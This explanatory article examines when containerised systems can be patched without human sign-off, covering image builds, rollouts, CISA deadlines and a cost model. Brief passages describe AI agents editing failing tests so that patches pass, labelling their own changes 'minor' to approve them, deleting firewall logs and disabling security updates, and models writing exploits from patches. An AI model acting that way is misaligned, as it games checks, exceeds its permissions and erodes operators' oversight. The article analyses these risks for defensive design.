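# Autonomous patching of containerised systems: when it is safe to deploy without human sign-off

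## Containers, patches and the points where a person can sign off

In autonomous patching, software repairs security flaws in other software and deploys the repairs without a person approving each one. The repairing software may be a simple program that installs updates every night, or an agent, which is an AI model that uses tools and chooses its own steps. In a containerised system, the programs being repaired run in containers, which are isolated running copies of a prepared package. Operators can replace a container with one started from a different package, so a bad patch is often easier to undo than on an ordinary server, which makes it more tempting to deploy patches unattended.

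Speed matters because attackers are more likely to build attacks on a flaw once it becomes public. In *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, the patching handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) describe a trade-off that many organisations have struggled with. Deploying a patch quickly gives attackers less time but raises the risk of breaking something. Testing it first lowers that risk but gives attackers more time, uses up staff and can still miss problems. Souppaya and Scarfone say plainly that no organisation can keep up with patching without automation. Machines should therefore install patches, but whether a person should still approve each one is a separate question. To answer it, it helps to know how containerised software gets from a developer to the public.

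### From source code to production

A shop might take orders through a small web service written in Python. The service consists of the shop's source code, a few libraries that other people wrote, and the Python runtime that executes them.

A build tool packs all of this into a container image, a fixed, read-only package of a program and the files it needs. The image is a stack of layers, each of which adds, deletes or changes files. *Understanding the image layers*, a guide from Docker, the company that popularised containers, describes a Python application much like the shop's. The first layer holds basic commands and a package manager, the second the Python runtime, the third a list of the libraries the application needs, the fourth those libraries, and the fifth the application's source code. Nobody can change a layer once it has been created, so to move to a newer version of one library,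 a developer edits the list, and the build tool makes new third, fourth and fifth layers and reuses the first two.

The build tool then sends the image to a registry, a storage service from which other machines can fetch it. An image in a registry can be named by tag or by digest. A tag, such as "1.4" or "latest", is a label that people can move from one image to another. A digest is a cryptographic fingerprint of the image's contents, so it identifies one exact image. If someone moves a tag while machines are still fetching the image, some copies of the service may run the old code and others the new. Partly for this reason, Kubernetes' *Images* recommends naming images by digest. It also advises against using "latest" in production, the live system that customers use, because the tag obscures which version is running and makes it harder to return to the previous one. A manager who approves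 "orders, version 1.4" therefore can't be sure which image will run unless the approval specifies the digest.

A container is a running copy of the image, and the physical or virtual machine it runs on is a node. A node can hold many containers, which are isolated from each other but share the node's kernel, the core of its operating system. The shop might run three containers of its service on three nodes, so that customers can still order when one machine breaks. An operator writes a description (three copies, this image, a set amount of memory), and an orchestrator, usually the open-source system Kubernetes, automatically starts, stops and replaces containers until what is running matches the description.

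The package stays the same throughout this process. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) lists building, testing and accrediting exactly the same thing as one of the key benefits of containers for an organisation.

### Flaws and patches

Suppose one of the shop's libraries, which reads files that customers upload, mishandles a certain kind of malformed file. Under the definition in the CVE Program's *Terminology*, this flaw is a vulnerability if someone can exploit it to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The CVE Program is an international effort to catalogue vulnerabilities. It gives each one a unique CVE number, so that researchers, vendors and scanning tools can identify it consistently. The finder requests the number from the programme or from an organisation authorised to assign one. According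 to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the entry must describe the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. The entry does not come with a fix, and the bodies that assign the numbers do not help with one.

An exploit is the code, data or sequence of commands that takes advantage of a vulnerability. IEEE's explainer *Exploit* describes it as the mechanism that turns a flaw into an attack. In the shop's case, this would be a specially crafted upload. A patch, in Souppaya and Scarfone's definition, is a change to installed software that corrects a security or functional problem or adds a new capability. The library's new version may therefore contain a dozen unrelated changes along with the repair, and the shop gets all of them.

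An administrator patches a long-lived server in place. Souppaya and Scarfone list the usual steps: distribute the patch, confirm that it is authentic, install it, restart the program or reboot the machine if necessary, and resolve any problems. Installation can inadvertently change security settings and so create a new vulnerability. Undoing it may mean uninstalling the patch, reverting to the earlier version or restoring the machine from a backup. After some years, a server's state depends on every patch and manual edit it has received, so two servers that started out the same may respond differently to the same patch.

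A running container stays unchanged until a new one replaces it. To patch a library, a developer changes its version in the dependency list, the build tool produces a new image with a new digest, tests run against that image, and the orchestrator replaces the old containers with new ones. Kubernetes' *Containers* and Red Hat's *Immutable and certified containers* both give the rule as rebuilding and redeploying, and never changing the code in a running container.

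Kubernetes makes the swap gradually by default. The settings in Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime* allow up to a quarter of the copies to be missing and up to a quarter extra during an update, rounding the first figure down and the second up. The shop runs three copies, and a quarter of three is 0.75, so it can have none missing and one extra. Kubernetes therefore starts one new container, waits for it to come up, removes an old one and repeats. If the new image will not start, for example because somebody mistyped its name, the swap stalls and the three old copies keep serving customers. But a new version that starts normally and then miscalculates every price will replace all the old copies, unless someone has set up a check that catches the error.

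Rebuilding an image does not fix every flaw. The kernel, for example, belongs to the node, so rebuilding the order service does not fix a kernel vulnerability. Someone has to patch or replace the node.

For all this to work, images must be read-only and containers must also be ephemeral, meaning that they are built to be discarded and replaced, with nothing of lasting value stored inside. A running container can write files to its own directory, but the directory is deleted with the container. The shop therefore keeps its orders in an outside database, and Docker recommends volumes, storage areas that outlive any one container, for data that must last. Kubernetes manages containers inside wrappers called Pods, usually one container to a Pod. Kubernetes' *Pods* describes them as "relatively ephemeral, disposable entities". When a node fails, Kubernetes creates replacement Pods on a healthy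 node.

Replacing a container to patch it is much the same operation as replacing one after a breakdown, which a well-run system does often. Souppaya and Scarfone give cloud-based containers as an example of a platform where patching is less likely to disrupt operations than on a conventional server. Engineers used to conventional servers sometimes repair a flaw by hand inside a running container, but they lose the repair when the orchestrator next replaces that container with a fresh copy of the old, vulnerable image.

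### Four places to ask a person

On a traditional server, the administrator who installed a patch in effect also approved it. Containers remove this built-in approval. Chandramouli and colleagues point out that patching becomes largely the developers' job, that automation can then deploy the new image, and that an organisation may go from quarterly releases to weekly or daily ones. An organisation that still wants a person's approval has to build in a request for it, which it can do at four points.

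The earliest point where a person can sign off is when the change is written. The person decides what the patch will be by picking the new library version, editing the faulty lines or accepting a machine's draft. Without sign-off here, software writes the patch by itself. Removing only this sign-off is a modest step, because a draft cannot harm customers unless it is used.

The next point where a person can sign off is merging, when a change is added to the main version of the source code in the developers' shared repository. A second person has usually read the change by then. Without sign-off here, a change enters the code from which all later images are built, and possibly no one has looked at it except its author, which may be a machine. Even a careful reviewer sees only the source code, not the image that customers receive. If the build fetches whichever library versions are newest that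 day, the image can contain code the reviewer never saw.

Starting the release is a separate decision, often made by a different person. On GitHub, a widely used host for source code, a team can hold a deployment until a reviewer approves it. The team can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, and only one has to approve (GitHub, *Deployments and environments*). The reviewer may care less about the code than about the circumstances, such as whether the shop is in the middle of a sale. Without sign-off at this point, every merged change that passes its tests goes to production automatically. Engineers call this continuous deployment, and they were using it for their own changes well before AI agents.

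The last point at which a person can sign off is partway through the release, when they can allow it to continue. Argo Rollouts, an add-on for Kubernetes, can release a new version in steps. In the demonstration in its *Getting Started* guide, one copy in five gets the new version, and the release then waits, with no time limit, until someone promotes it to the next step. Without sign-off here, whether the release continues depends on a timer or a measurement. Approval at this point comes too late for customers whose orders have already gone through the first updated copy.

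"Without human sign-off" can therefore describe very different arrangements. At one company, developers write and merge every patch and the release follows automatically, so a person has approved each change but not the release. At another, an AI agent writes and merges the patches and an engineer approves the release, but the engineer may not know what is in the image. Unattended deployment in the strict sense means that a change reaches production without a person having approved that particular change. Someone will still have approved a general rule, such as allowing minor library updates to go out overnight, but most of the changes it covers did not exist when that person approved it.

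### Updaters, pipelines and agents

How much such a standing consent is worth depends on the automation that acts on it.

A scheduled updater runs at set times, such as every night. It checks for newer versions of the shop's libraries and installs or proposes whatever it finds, without assessing whether the shop needs the update.

A rule-based pipeline reacts to events under conditions that people wrote beforehand, however elaborate those conditions are. A merge triggers a build, and the build triggers tests. If the tests pass, the image goes to the registry, which can then trigger deployment. Chandramouli and colleagues described this chain in 2017. The *Well-Architected Framework*, a guide from the infrastructure software company HashiCorp, recommends automatically deploying updated containers whenever new images appear.

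An agent receives a goal, such as removing a particular vulnerability from the order service, and works out the steps. It might upgrade the library, find that the new version breaks the tests, and rewrite part of the shop's code to work with it. It might switch off file uploads instead, or it might edit the failing test. An engineer could defend the first two in the right circumstances, and sometimes even the third, but nobody specified any of them in advance.

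A reviewer can read the rules of an updater or a pipeline once and know what actions the program can take. The reviewer still cannot tell from those rules what next month's library release will contain, and a faulty or malicious release can pass through the pipeline as easily as a good one. With an agent, the reviewer can list its tools and permissions but not how it will use them. Permission to deploy without asking is different from permission to decide what to deploy. An organisation can separate the two by letting an agent draft the patch while a fixed pipeline, which the agent cannot alter, tests and releases it.

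### What putting the old image back can undo

If the shop's new image turns out to be bad, one command returns Kubernetes to the previous version. Kubernetes keeps records of ten old versions by default for this purpose. According to Kubernetes' *Deployments*, the command restores only the Pod template, which specifies the image to run and its settings. Going back to the old image also brings back the old vulnerability.

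Suppose the faulty version ran for twenty minutes, charged customers' cards at the wrong price, sent them confirmations, passed their orders to the warehouse, and perhaps saved records in a form that the old version cannot read. If the patch opened a new security hole, an attacker may also have copied the customer list. Restoring the old image reverses none of this. Containers are disposable only because everything of lasting value is kept outside them, so the damage a faulty one does there can remain after it is replaced.

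## What waiting for approval costs and what approval catches

Suppose the repaired version of the shop's file-reading library comes out on a Friday evening. The pipeline builds a new image, the image passes its tests, and an engineer will review the release on Monday morning. For about sixty hours, the shop runs code with a publicly known flaw while the repair is ready in the registry. The wait gives the engineer a chance to notice a problem with the patch. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is over the weekend, how often an engineer in that position spots a bad patch, and how much harm an attack or a bad patch would do.

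### How soon attackers use a published patch

Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. This used to take specialists weeks, which gave users time to update. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 publicly known flaws took a month or more to exploit. The paper then measures how far language models shorten that time.

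Researchers gave several Anthropic models 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs in web pages. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, built working exploits for eight of them without human help. The first took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. On 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public, the same model built eight exploits that turned an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. The Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The next best model built two of the Firefox exploits and none for Windows.

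A real attack is harder than these tests. The Firefox exploits ran against one component, not the whole browser, the Windows exploits started from an account already on the machine, and a criminal would also have to find targets and avoid detection. Even so, defenders can no longer count on exploit-writing to take weeks. For open-source software, attackers may not have to wait for the release. The Firefox repairs were visible in the public source code for a median of 19 days before users received them. Container images usually include many open-source libraries, so an attacker may start writing an exploit before there is a new version to approve.

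At least one attacker has automated the whole process of turning patches into attacks. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes a system that Google's threat researchers found on an exposed server in the autumn of 2026. The system watched for patches to popular web applications, used several language models to draft exploits, and ran those exploits, all without human involvement. The server also held data taken from victims. Two months earlier, the same researchers had said they knew of no fully autonomous attack system in use against real targets.

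Riley does not report the time from patch to exploit for that system, but does report it for flaws in PaperCut, a print-management product. Security researchers using language models had working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably used such models to build its exploits went on to hit hundreds of organisations. Other attackers were already using the same flaws before disclosure, so faster patching would not have helped their victims.

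Attackers were also fast without much help from AI. In the third quarter of 2026, exploitation of high-severity flaws began on average three days after disclosure, according to figures from the security firm Rapid7 reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked mentioned AI as a working part of an attack, and a Rapid7 vice president said that a wave of AI-driven exploitation "hasn't materialized". He said this three weeks before Google's announcement, but a single system on a single server would probably not have changed his mind. The three-day average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, of which Rapid7 counted 43 new ones in the quarter, so it indicates how soon attacks begin but not how likely a flaw is to be attacked.

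The closest evidence to the shop's situation comes from decoys that the security firm VulnCheck put on the public internet in seven countries in November 2026. The decoys were containers running a vulnerable version of OpenEMR, a medical-records program. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that the first attacks arrived on 9 November, one day after the first batch of flaws received CVE numbers. By 27 November the decoys had recorded 1,053 attacks from only 12 internet addresses. Attackers could have stolen a clinic's database password while it waited from Friday to Monday for approval to patch.

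### Deadlines measured in days

The US government has responded with shorter deadlines. On 10 June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets how quickly civilian federal agencies must fix a flaw. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

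Each deadline depends on four factors, which Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists:

- whether the vulnerable system is publicly exposed
- whether the flaw is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used
- whether an attacker can automate every step of exploiting it
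- whether a successful attacker gets total control of the system or only partial control

Press coverage left some doubt about when the shortest deadline applies. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* gave a flaw that meets all four criteria as its example of a three-day case. In AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, the CISA official Chris Butera said that three were enough. Butera's version matches the full decision table in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide for agencies from a vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Its sixteen rows reduce to these:

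| Factors present | Deadline |
|---|---|
| All four | 3 days, plus a forensic check for signs of a break-in |
| Any three | 3 days, plus the forensic check if the flaw is in the catalogue and gives total control |
| Any two | 14 days, or 60 days if the two are automation and total control |
| Catalogue listing only | 14 days |
| Public exposure only, or automation only | 60 days |
| Total control only, or none | The next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild |

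The last row may be stricter for containers than it looks. An old server might go years between major upgrades, but a team that rebuilds its images every week would, on a plain reading, fix even the least urgent flaws within a week if the rebuild picks up the repaired version.

Agencies must start meeting these deadlines by 7 December 2026, 180 days after CISA issued the directive. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services, confirms the date and imposes its own matching rules on cloud providers from the same day, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. It says the deadlines are maximums and providers should fix flaws much faster.

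Some of the inputs a program would need to apply the table are missing. CISA publishes ratings for automation and control, but Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of CVE entries had them when the directive came out. (Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own ratings to fill the gap.) FedRAMP tells cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't, which is a sensible default for a pipeline too. The catalogue was also missing all of the OpenEMR flaws when Baines wrote, almost four weeks after the attacks began. A pipeline that speeds up patching only for catalogued flaws would have treated them as less urgent than they were.

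The forensic check creates a problem specific to containers, because replacing a container wipes its memory along with its files. CISA's guidance, as Inside Privacy summarises it, is to collect the required evidence first and then apply critical patches, both within 24 hours of the flaw's entry in the catalogue. That evidence includes the contents of memory, which are lost when a machine is switched off. An unattended patcher that reacts within minutes could therefore fix the flaw but erase the evidence that someone had already exploited it. The patcher needs to save a copy of the old container's memory and files before replacing it, at least when the flaw is already in the catalogue.

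None of these rules requires anyone to deploy without approval. Three days is enough for a person to read a change, and Butera told reporters that CISA had chosen three days over 24 hours because agencies could manage it. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious". Sometimes agencies get even less time. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported on a Tuesday in October that agencies had until that Thursday to deal with the flaws.

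Most organisations are far slower than this. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, cited by CISA officials quoted in CyberScoop, found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. These figures are a strong argument for automating patching but a weaker one for removing approval. A full fix also involves finding the affected systems, testing the patch and installing it on every machine, and Verizon's figures don't separate out the days spent waiting for approval. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise tells organisations to "update by default", which means installing updates unless there is a reason to hold them back. Many organisations currently require a reason to install them.

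### Most flaws never lead to an attack

One argument for waiting for approval is that there are many flaws and attackers use very few of them. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that severity scores are not enough to set priorities among so many, and that security teams also need to know which flaws attackers are using, which systems are exposed and what a break-in would cost. In November 2026, the technology site Clubic reported VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*). VulnCheck's figure for flaws that AI discovered was 1% (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

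Percentages like these need some care. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, shows the number of published flaws beside the number listed as exploited but deliberately gives no ratio. The count of published flaws may have grown partly because more organisations now issue CVE numbers, which would lower the exploited share even if attackers were just as busy. Attacks that go unnoticed are also missing from the data.

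In *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Microsoft security researchers Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) also found that attacks concentrate in a small, high-impact subset of flaws. Of Rapid7's 43 newly exploited flaws, 34 required neither a password nor any action by a user. The OpenEMR case shows the same pattern on a small scale. More than 100 flaws in the program became public in November, and the decoys recorded attacks on six of them. A clinic would apparently have lost nothing over those weeks by waiting for approval to patch the other ninety or so. It could not have known in advance exactly which six would be attacked, but a good guess would have helped a lot in deciding which patches should not wait.

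CISA's table is one way to guess which flaws are urgent. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of the flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. By those figures, the argument for skipping approval to save time is strongest for perhaps one patch in a hundred.

### What a reviewer notices

Waiting for approval is worthwhile only if approval catches something, and there is little evidence on how much it catches. Anthropic has published some evidence from Claude Code, a tool in which an AI agent works on a developer's computer. At first, the agent had to ask permission before changing files, running commands or using the network. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of these requests, and that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic calls this approval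 fatigue and says it appeared within weeks of launch.

The 93% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attentive user would have approved just as many requests if 93% of them were harmless. Measuring how well approval catches harmful requests would require planting some among the ordinary ones and counting how many users refused, and Anthropic reports no such test of its users. It does report one of the automatic checker that now handles many of the approvals, which found that the checker stops about 83% of the agent's overeager actions before they happen. Approving a command while programming also differs from approving a release, which an engineer may do twice a week with more time and more at stake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less. But its account of fatigue is plausible, and an engineer facing forty library updates is in much the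 same position as its users.

The 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report, from Google's long-running DORA research programme on software delivery, found that companies delivered software more slowly if significant changes needed approval from a senior manager or a change-approval board, a committee outside the team. It found no evidence that these companies' changes failed less often. The report is based on a survey, so it can't rule out that companies with fragile systems are more likely to set up boards. Its findings are also much weaker evidence against review by a second engineer who knows the code, and DORA itself recommends that colleagues review each other's changes as they write them.

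What the reviewer can see probably matters more than their rank. A routine library update may change only a version number in the shop's own code. Unless the engineer reads the library's new code, which few people have time to do, approval only confirms that the tests passed, and a program can check that. But an experienced engineer may see at once that a patch would leave orders in a form the old image cannot read, or may know that a big sale starts in an hour. Tests are unlikely to catch either problem.

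### Comparing the two losses

A simple calculation can compare the expected loss from waiting with the expected damage that review prevents. Let q be the chance that a patch is harmful, c the share of harmful patches that a reviewer would catch, and D the average damage from a harmful patch after staged release and rollback have limited it. Let h be the chance that an attacker exploits the unpatched flaw during the wait, and L the resulting loss.

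If the shop deploys unattended, its expected damage from a bad patch is q × D. With a reviewer, this falls to q × (1 − c) × D, but the shop takes on an expected loss of h × L while it waits. Subtracting one from the other, deploying unattended is better when

q × c × D < h × L

Approval is worth waiting for when it prevents more damage than the delay allows. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of patches are harmful, a reviewer catches half of them, and each harmful patch does $20,000 of damage. Approval then prevents an average of $200 of damage per patch. If the chance of an attack during the wait is 0.5% and the attack would cost $500,000, waiting costs an average of $2,500 per patch, so the organisation should deploy without approval.

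A few changes to these invented numbers reverse the answer, and sometimes reverse it back:

| Case | Damage approval prevents | Loss from waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $200 | $2,500 | Deploy unattended |
| A harmful patch does $2 million of damage | $20,000 | $2,500 | Wait |
| $2 million of damage, but the reviewer catches only 5% | $2,000 | $2,500 | Deploy unattended |
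| $20,000 of damage, and approval takes two hours instead of three days | $200 | $69 | Wait |

The second case could be a patch that corrupts the order database, which restoring the old image would not repair. The third is the same patch, but with a tired reviewer. If the patch would do $2 million of damage, waiting for approval is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than about 6% of harmful patches. That is a low rate, but nobody has shown that a person clicking through a long queue would exceed it.

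In the fourth case, the chance of attack is 0.5% over a three-day wait and builds up evenly, so a two-hour wait carries one thirty-sixth of that risk. Much of the case against approval therefore applies only when approval is slow. An organisation with engineers on duty around the clock can have a person judge each patch with very little delay. However, the calculation leaves out what that person costs. Approval has an advantage of only $131 in this case, which may not cover the cost of waking an engineer at three in the morning.

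The calculation also leaves out some effects of waiting. A reviewer sometimes holds up a good patch for no reason, which lengthens the exposure. But other users may discover over the weekend that a library's new version is broken or malicious, so the shop can benefit from waiting even if its own engineer would have noticed nothing. It is simplest to count those discoveries in c. Skipping approval does not bring the exposure to zero, because some copies still run the old code during a staged release.

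The shop could also make waiting safer by switching off file uploads until Monday. This would bring h close to zero for this flaw but annoy some customers. CISA's directive allows for this kind of measure, since taking a system off the public internet can change its deadline, according to Inside Privacy.

How reliable the answer is depends on its inputs. The least well known is c, which neither Anthropic's figures nor DORA's survey measures. The published percentages don't measure h, either. VulnCheck's 1.4% is the share of flaws that anyone ever exploits anywhere, while the shop needs the chance that somebody exploits this flaw against this service by Monday. That chance will be far below 1.4% for most flaws, but it could be well above it for a flaw like the worst ones in OpenEMR, on a service open to the internet. In the first case, unattended deployment is better as long as h is above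 0.04%, or one in 2,500, so a rough estimate is often good enough.

An operator can estimate q by counting the past updates it had to undo, although that record is a poor guide to patches written by an AI model. L depends on what an attacker could reach from the service, and most organisations can only guess at it. D is easier to estimate because a team can deliberately release a bad version in a test environment and see how long recovery takes and what remains broken.

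A single average for D can still hide a rare, severe loss. An average of $20,000 might come from a hundred bad patches, of which ninety-nine do no lasting harm and one destroys $2 million worth of data. Deploying all of them unattended would look cheap on average, but the shop would do better to require approval only for the kind of patch that could destroy data. Its engineer would then get fewer requests than if every patch needed approval and, if Anthropic is right about fatigue, would read each one more carefully.

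## Choosing which changes may go out unattended

If the shop wants to require approval only for patches that could do lasting damage, it has to decide in advance which patches those are, because having a person judge each one as it arrives would amount to requiring approval for all of them. The shop therefore sorts changes into classes, such as minor library updates or database upgrades, and decides for each class how much software may do without approval.

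### Reversibility and blast radius

Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points*, a guide for engineers who use AI agents to run software, sorts actions by two properties. Reversibility is whether someone can undo an unintended result completely, without permanent consequences. Blast radius is how widely the harm spreads if the action goes wrong. For each combination, Microsoft sets the most autonomy an agent should have:

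| Reversibility | Blast radius | Most autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The agent acts alone |
| High | Medium | The agent acts once a person approves |
| Low | Low | The agent acts once a person approves |
| Low | Medium or high | The agent only suggests, and a person acts |

The table has no row for changes that are easy to undo but have a high blast radius, which are common in containerised systems. Forty services may share a base image, the lower layers that hold the basic commands and the language runtime. Rebuilding it changes all forty, but the operator can return each one to its old image with one command. In such cases the operator can often reduce the blast radius by releasing the rebuild to one service at a time. This makes it forty small changes, provided that a fault in the first service shows up before the second gets the new image.

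The table also omits how long a fault takes to show up, although Microsoft mentions it in the text. Its example is a change to a pipeline's settings, which is reversible in theory but may leave only seconds between noticing an error and its impact. Suppose the shop takes 600 orders an hour and a new version gets every price wrong. If an alarm goes off after five minutes, 50 orders are wrong, but if the first sign is a customer's complaint eight hours later, the number is 4,800. The patch and the rollback command are the same in both cases, so an engineer can't estimate the blast radius without knowing how soon somebody would notice.

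The reversibility rating should cover state as well as the container. Microsoft's definition already does, since it counts an action as reversible only if it can be completely undone. But an engineer thinking only about the container may rate reversibility "high" because the old image is still in the registry. Rating a change by the least reversible thing it can affect is safer. For the order service, that could be a customer's card or the format of the order records.

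The table also leaves out confidence in the tests. It covers how much damage a bad change would do, not how likely a change is to be bad. Microsoft expects teams to widen an agent's autonomy as their confidence grows but does not say how much confidence is enough. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Security Standard* (2026), the patching rules of the UK's benefits ministry, has teams assign four tiers of automated response by risk, confidence and potential impact. The tiers range from a notification to pre-approved containment or repair. When confidence is low, an accountable person has to decide.

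Microsoft counts production deployments among the changes with low reversibility and requires approval for any change an agent starts in production, however well the team has tested the agent's instructions. This classification seems to conflict with its own definition, because a team can completely undo some releases of a service that stores no data. Microsoft's other reason, that most regulated environments require approval anyway, is stronger. The approval rule covers only agents, so it does not prevent a fixed pipeline from deploying a patch that an agent drafted.

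### Five questions for each class

Adding the missing factors to Microsoft's two gives a procedure. The team takes a class of changes and asks these questions in order:

1. Does the change alter the safeguards themselves, such as who has access, what the tests check or what the patching software may do? If so, a person approves it, because a fault could disable the means of noticing or undoing it.
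2. Can the team undo all the effects, including those on data and on other companies' systems, in a time it has measured? If not, a person approves.
3. How much harm could a fault do before the team has noticed and undone it? If the answer is more than the business has agreed to risk, the team releases to fewer copies at a time. If it is still too much, a person approves.
4. Would the tests catch the kinds of fault this class tends to have? The team can find out by planting some, such as a wrong price or an unreadable record, and seeing whether the pipeline stops. Until it has done so, a person approves.
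5. Is the class's record long and clean enough?

The procedure deliberately leaves out urgency. Waiting is riskier when attackers are already using a flaw, but that doesn't make a database upgrade any easier to undo. For a change that is both urgent and hard to reverse, the team needs quick approval from an on-call engineer or a temporary safeguard, such as switching off uploads. The Department for Work and Pensions sets separate deadlines for the safeguard and the patch on its most automated systems. Teams must block the route of attack for a critical flaw within 12 hours and install the patch within five days of its release.

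### Eight changes

The verdicts below assume that the shop's tests and alarms are reasonably good.

| Change | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Base-image rebuild of a stateless service | Unattended, one service at a time |
| Minor library update | Unattended if the tests exercise the library |
| Major version jump | A person approves |
| Source code written by an agent | A person reads it before merging, and the release can then be unattended |
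| Node kernel update | Unattended, one node at a time, except on nodes that hold data |
| Database engine update | A person approves and watches |
| Credential rotation | Unattended if a fixed program does it, but not an agent |
| Network-policy change | A person approves any loosening, but some tightening can be unattended |

A base-image rebuild is the best candidate for unattended deployment. A stateless service keeps no data of its own, and new versions of the basic commands or the runtime seldom change what the service writes to an outside database. Failures are often obvious, such as the program not starting. Waiting between updating one service and the next matters more here than for the other changes, because the same fault could be in all forty services.

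A minor library update is riskier because the library does some of the application's work. By convention, a publisher labels an update "minor" when existing uses should keep working, but publishers make mistakes. The tests therefore need to cover what the shop uses the library for. For the file-reading library, that means opening real customer files of each type. *How to manage third party software dependencies*, from the UK's housing ministry (MHCLG), recommends updating frequently instead of in "big bang" batches, so that each change is small enough to test automatically.

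Publishers use a major version jump to warn that existing uses may break. Developers often have to rewrite the shop's code to fit, and sometimes the tests as well, and a test just rewritten to pass is weak evidence that the update works. An agent can still do most of the work, but a person should check how the library's behaviour has changed, particularly in what it writes to storage.

Calling a patch "agent-written" identifies its author but not what it changes. One such patch may correct a single length check and the next may reorganise how the shop stores orders, so a good record on the first kind is weak evidence about the second. Human approval is most useful here before the code is merged, because the reviewer reads the actual lines. After that, the release can follow the same rules as for code written by a person. A team might later exempt a narrow class of patches from this review,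 such as those that change fewer than ten lines and touch neither tests nor stored data, if a fixed program enforces those limits.

A kernel update affects every container on the node but does not change their images. The team moves the containers to other nodes, replaces or reboots the empty node, and checks it before going on to the next. CCAT's *Patch Management and Supply Chain*, documentation hosted by the University of Cologne, recommends this for CCAT's own machines, with one reboot at a time and a health check after each. It also tells operators to exclude the Docker engine, the program that runs the containers, from automatic updates, because updating it restarts every container on the machine. Kernel updates need human sign-off on nodes with databases on their own disks and in clusters too full to spare a node.

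Updating the database engine is the clearest case for requiring human approval. The new engine may rewrite the files on disk in a format the old one can't read. The team could restore last night's backup and run the old engine on it, but would lose today's orders. Some small engine updates don't change the format, and a team that has rehearsed rolling them back could eventually treat them as a separate class of change. Even then, a bad update could affect every service that uses the database.

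A credential is a password or key that a program uses to prove its identity, and rotating it means replacing it with a new one. Microsoft requires explicit approval whenever an agent reads or writes secrets, and under the first question above the change would also go to a person. Scheduled rotation by a fixed program should be an exception, because most of the process can be reversed. The program issues the new key while the old one still works, switches the services over, and cancels the old key only when nothing has used it for some days. No AI model sees either key. If the old key has leaked, a person should decide how soon to cancel it, since a thief can use it until then, but cancelling it too early may stop the shop.

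A network policy is a set of rules about which containers may exchange traffic. Loosening a rule needs approval because, although an operator can restore the old rules in seconds, an attacker may already have copied the customer list through the open connection. Rules can sometimes be tightened without approval. *AI Principles*, guidance from the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, accepts that an AI system may isolate machines or slow traffic during an attack without asking first. The council also asks whether attackers could exploit this to shut a service down. Pre-approved isolation should therefore apply only to named services and expire after a set time.

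### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

In May 2026 the cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) gave stricter advice about agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the other agencies co-wrote, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The agencies say a person should approve beforehand any action where an error would do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also say that the people who design or run the system must decide which actions need approval. This matters for patching because an agent that can label its own change "minor" can in effect approve it.

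In one of the guidance's scenarios, an agent that installs patches on company devices can write to files almost anywhere on them. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. A nightly updater could not have acted on the second request. In another example, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running switches off security updates to avoid reboots. The agencies conclude that, until security practices and standards mature, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

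The same agencies are telling organisations to patch faster and with less human effort. CISA, one of the co-authors, set the three-day deadlines for federal agencies. The UK's NCSC recommends turning on automatic updates where possible, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for 'vulnerability patch wave'*. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* calls for prompt patching and more automation because attackers are using AI.

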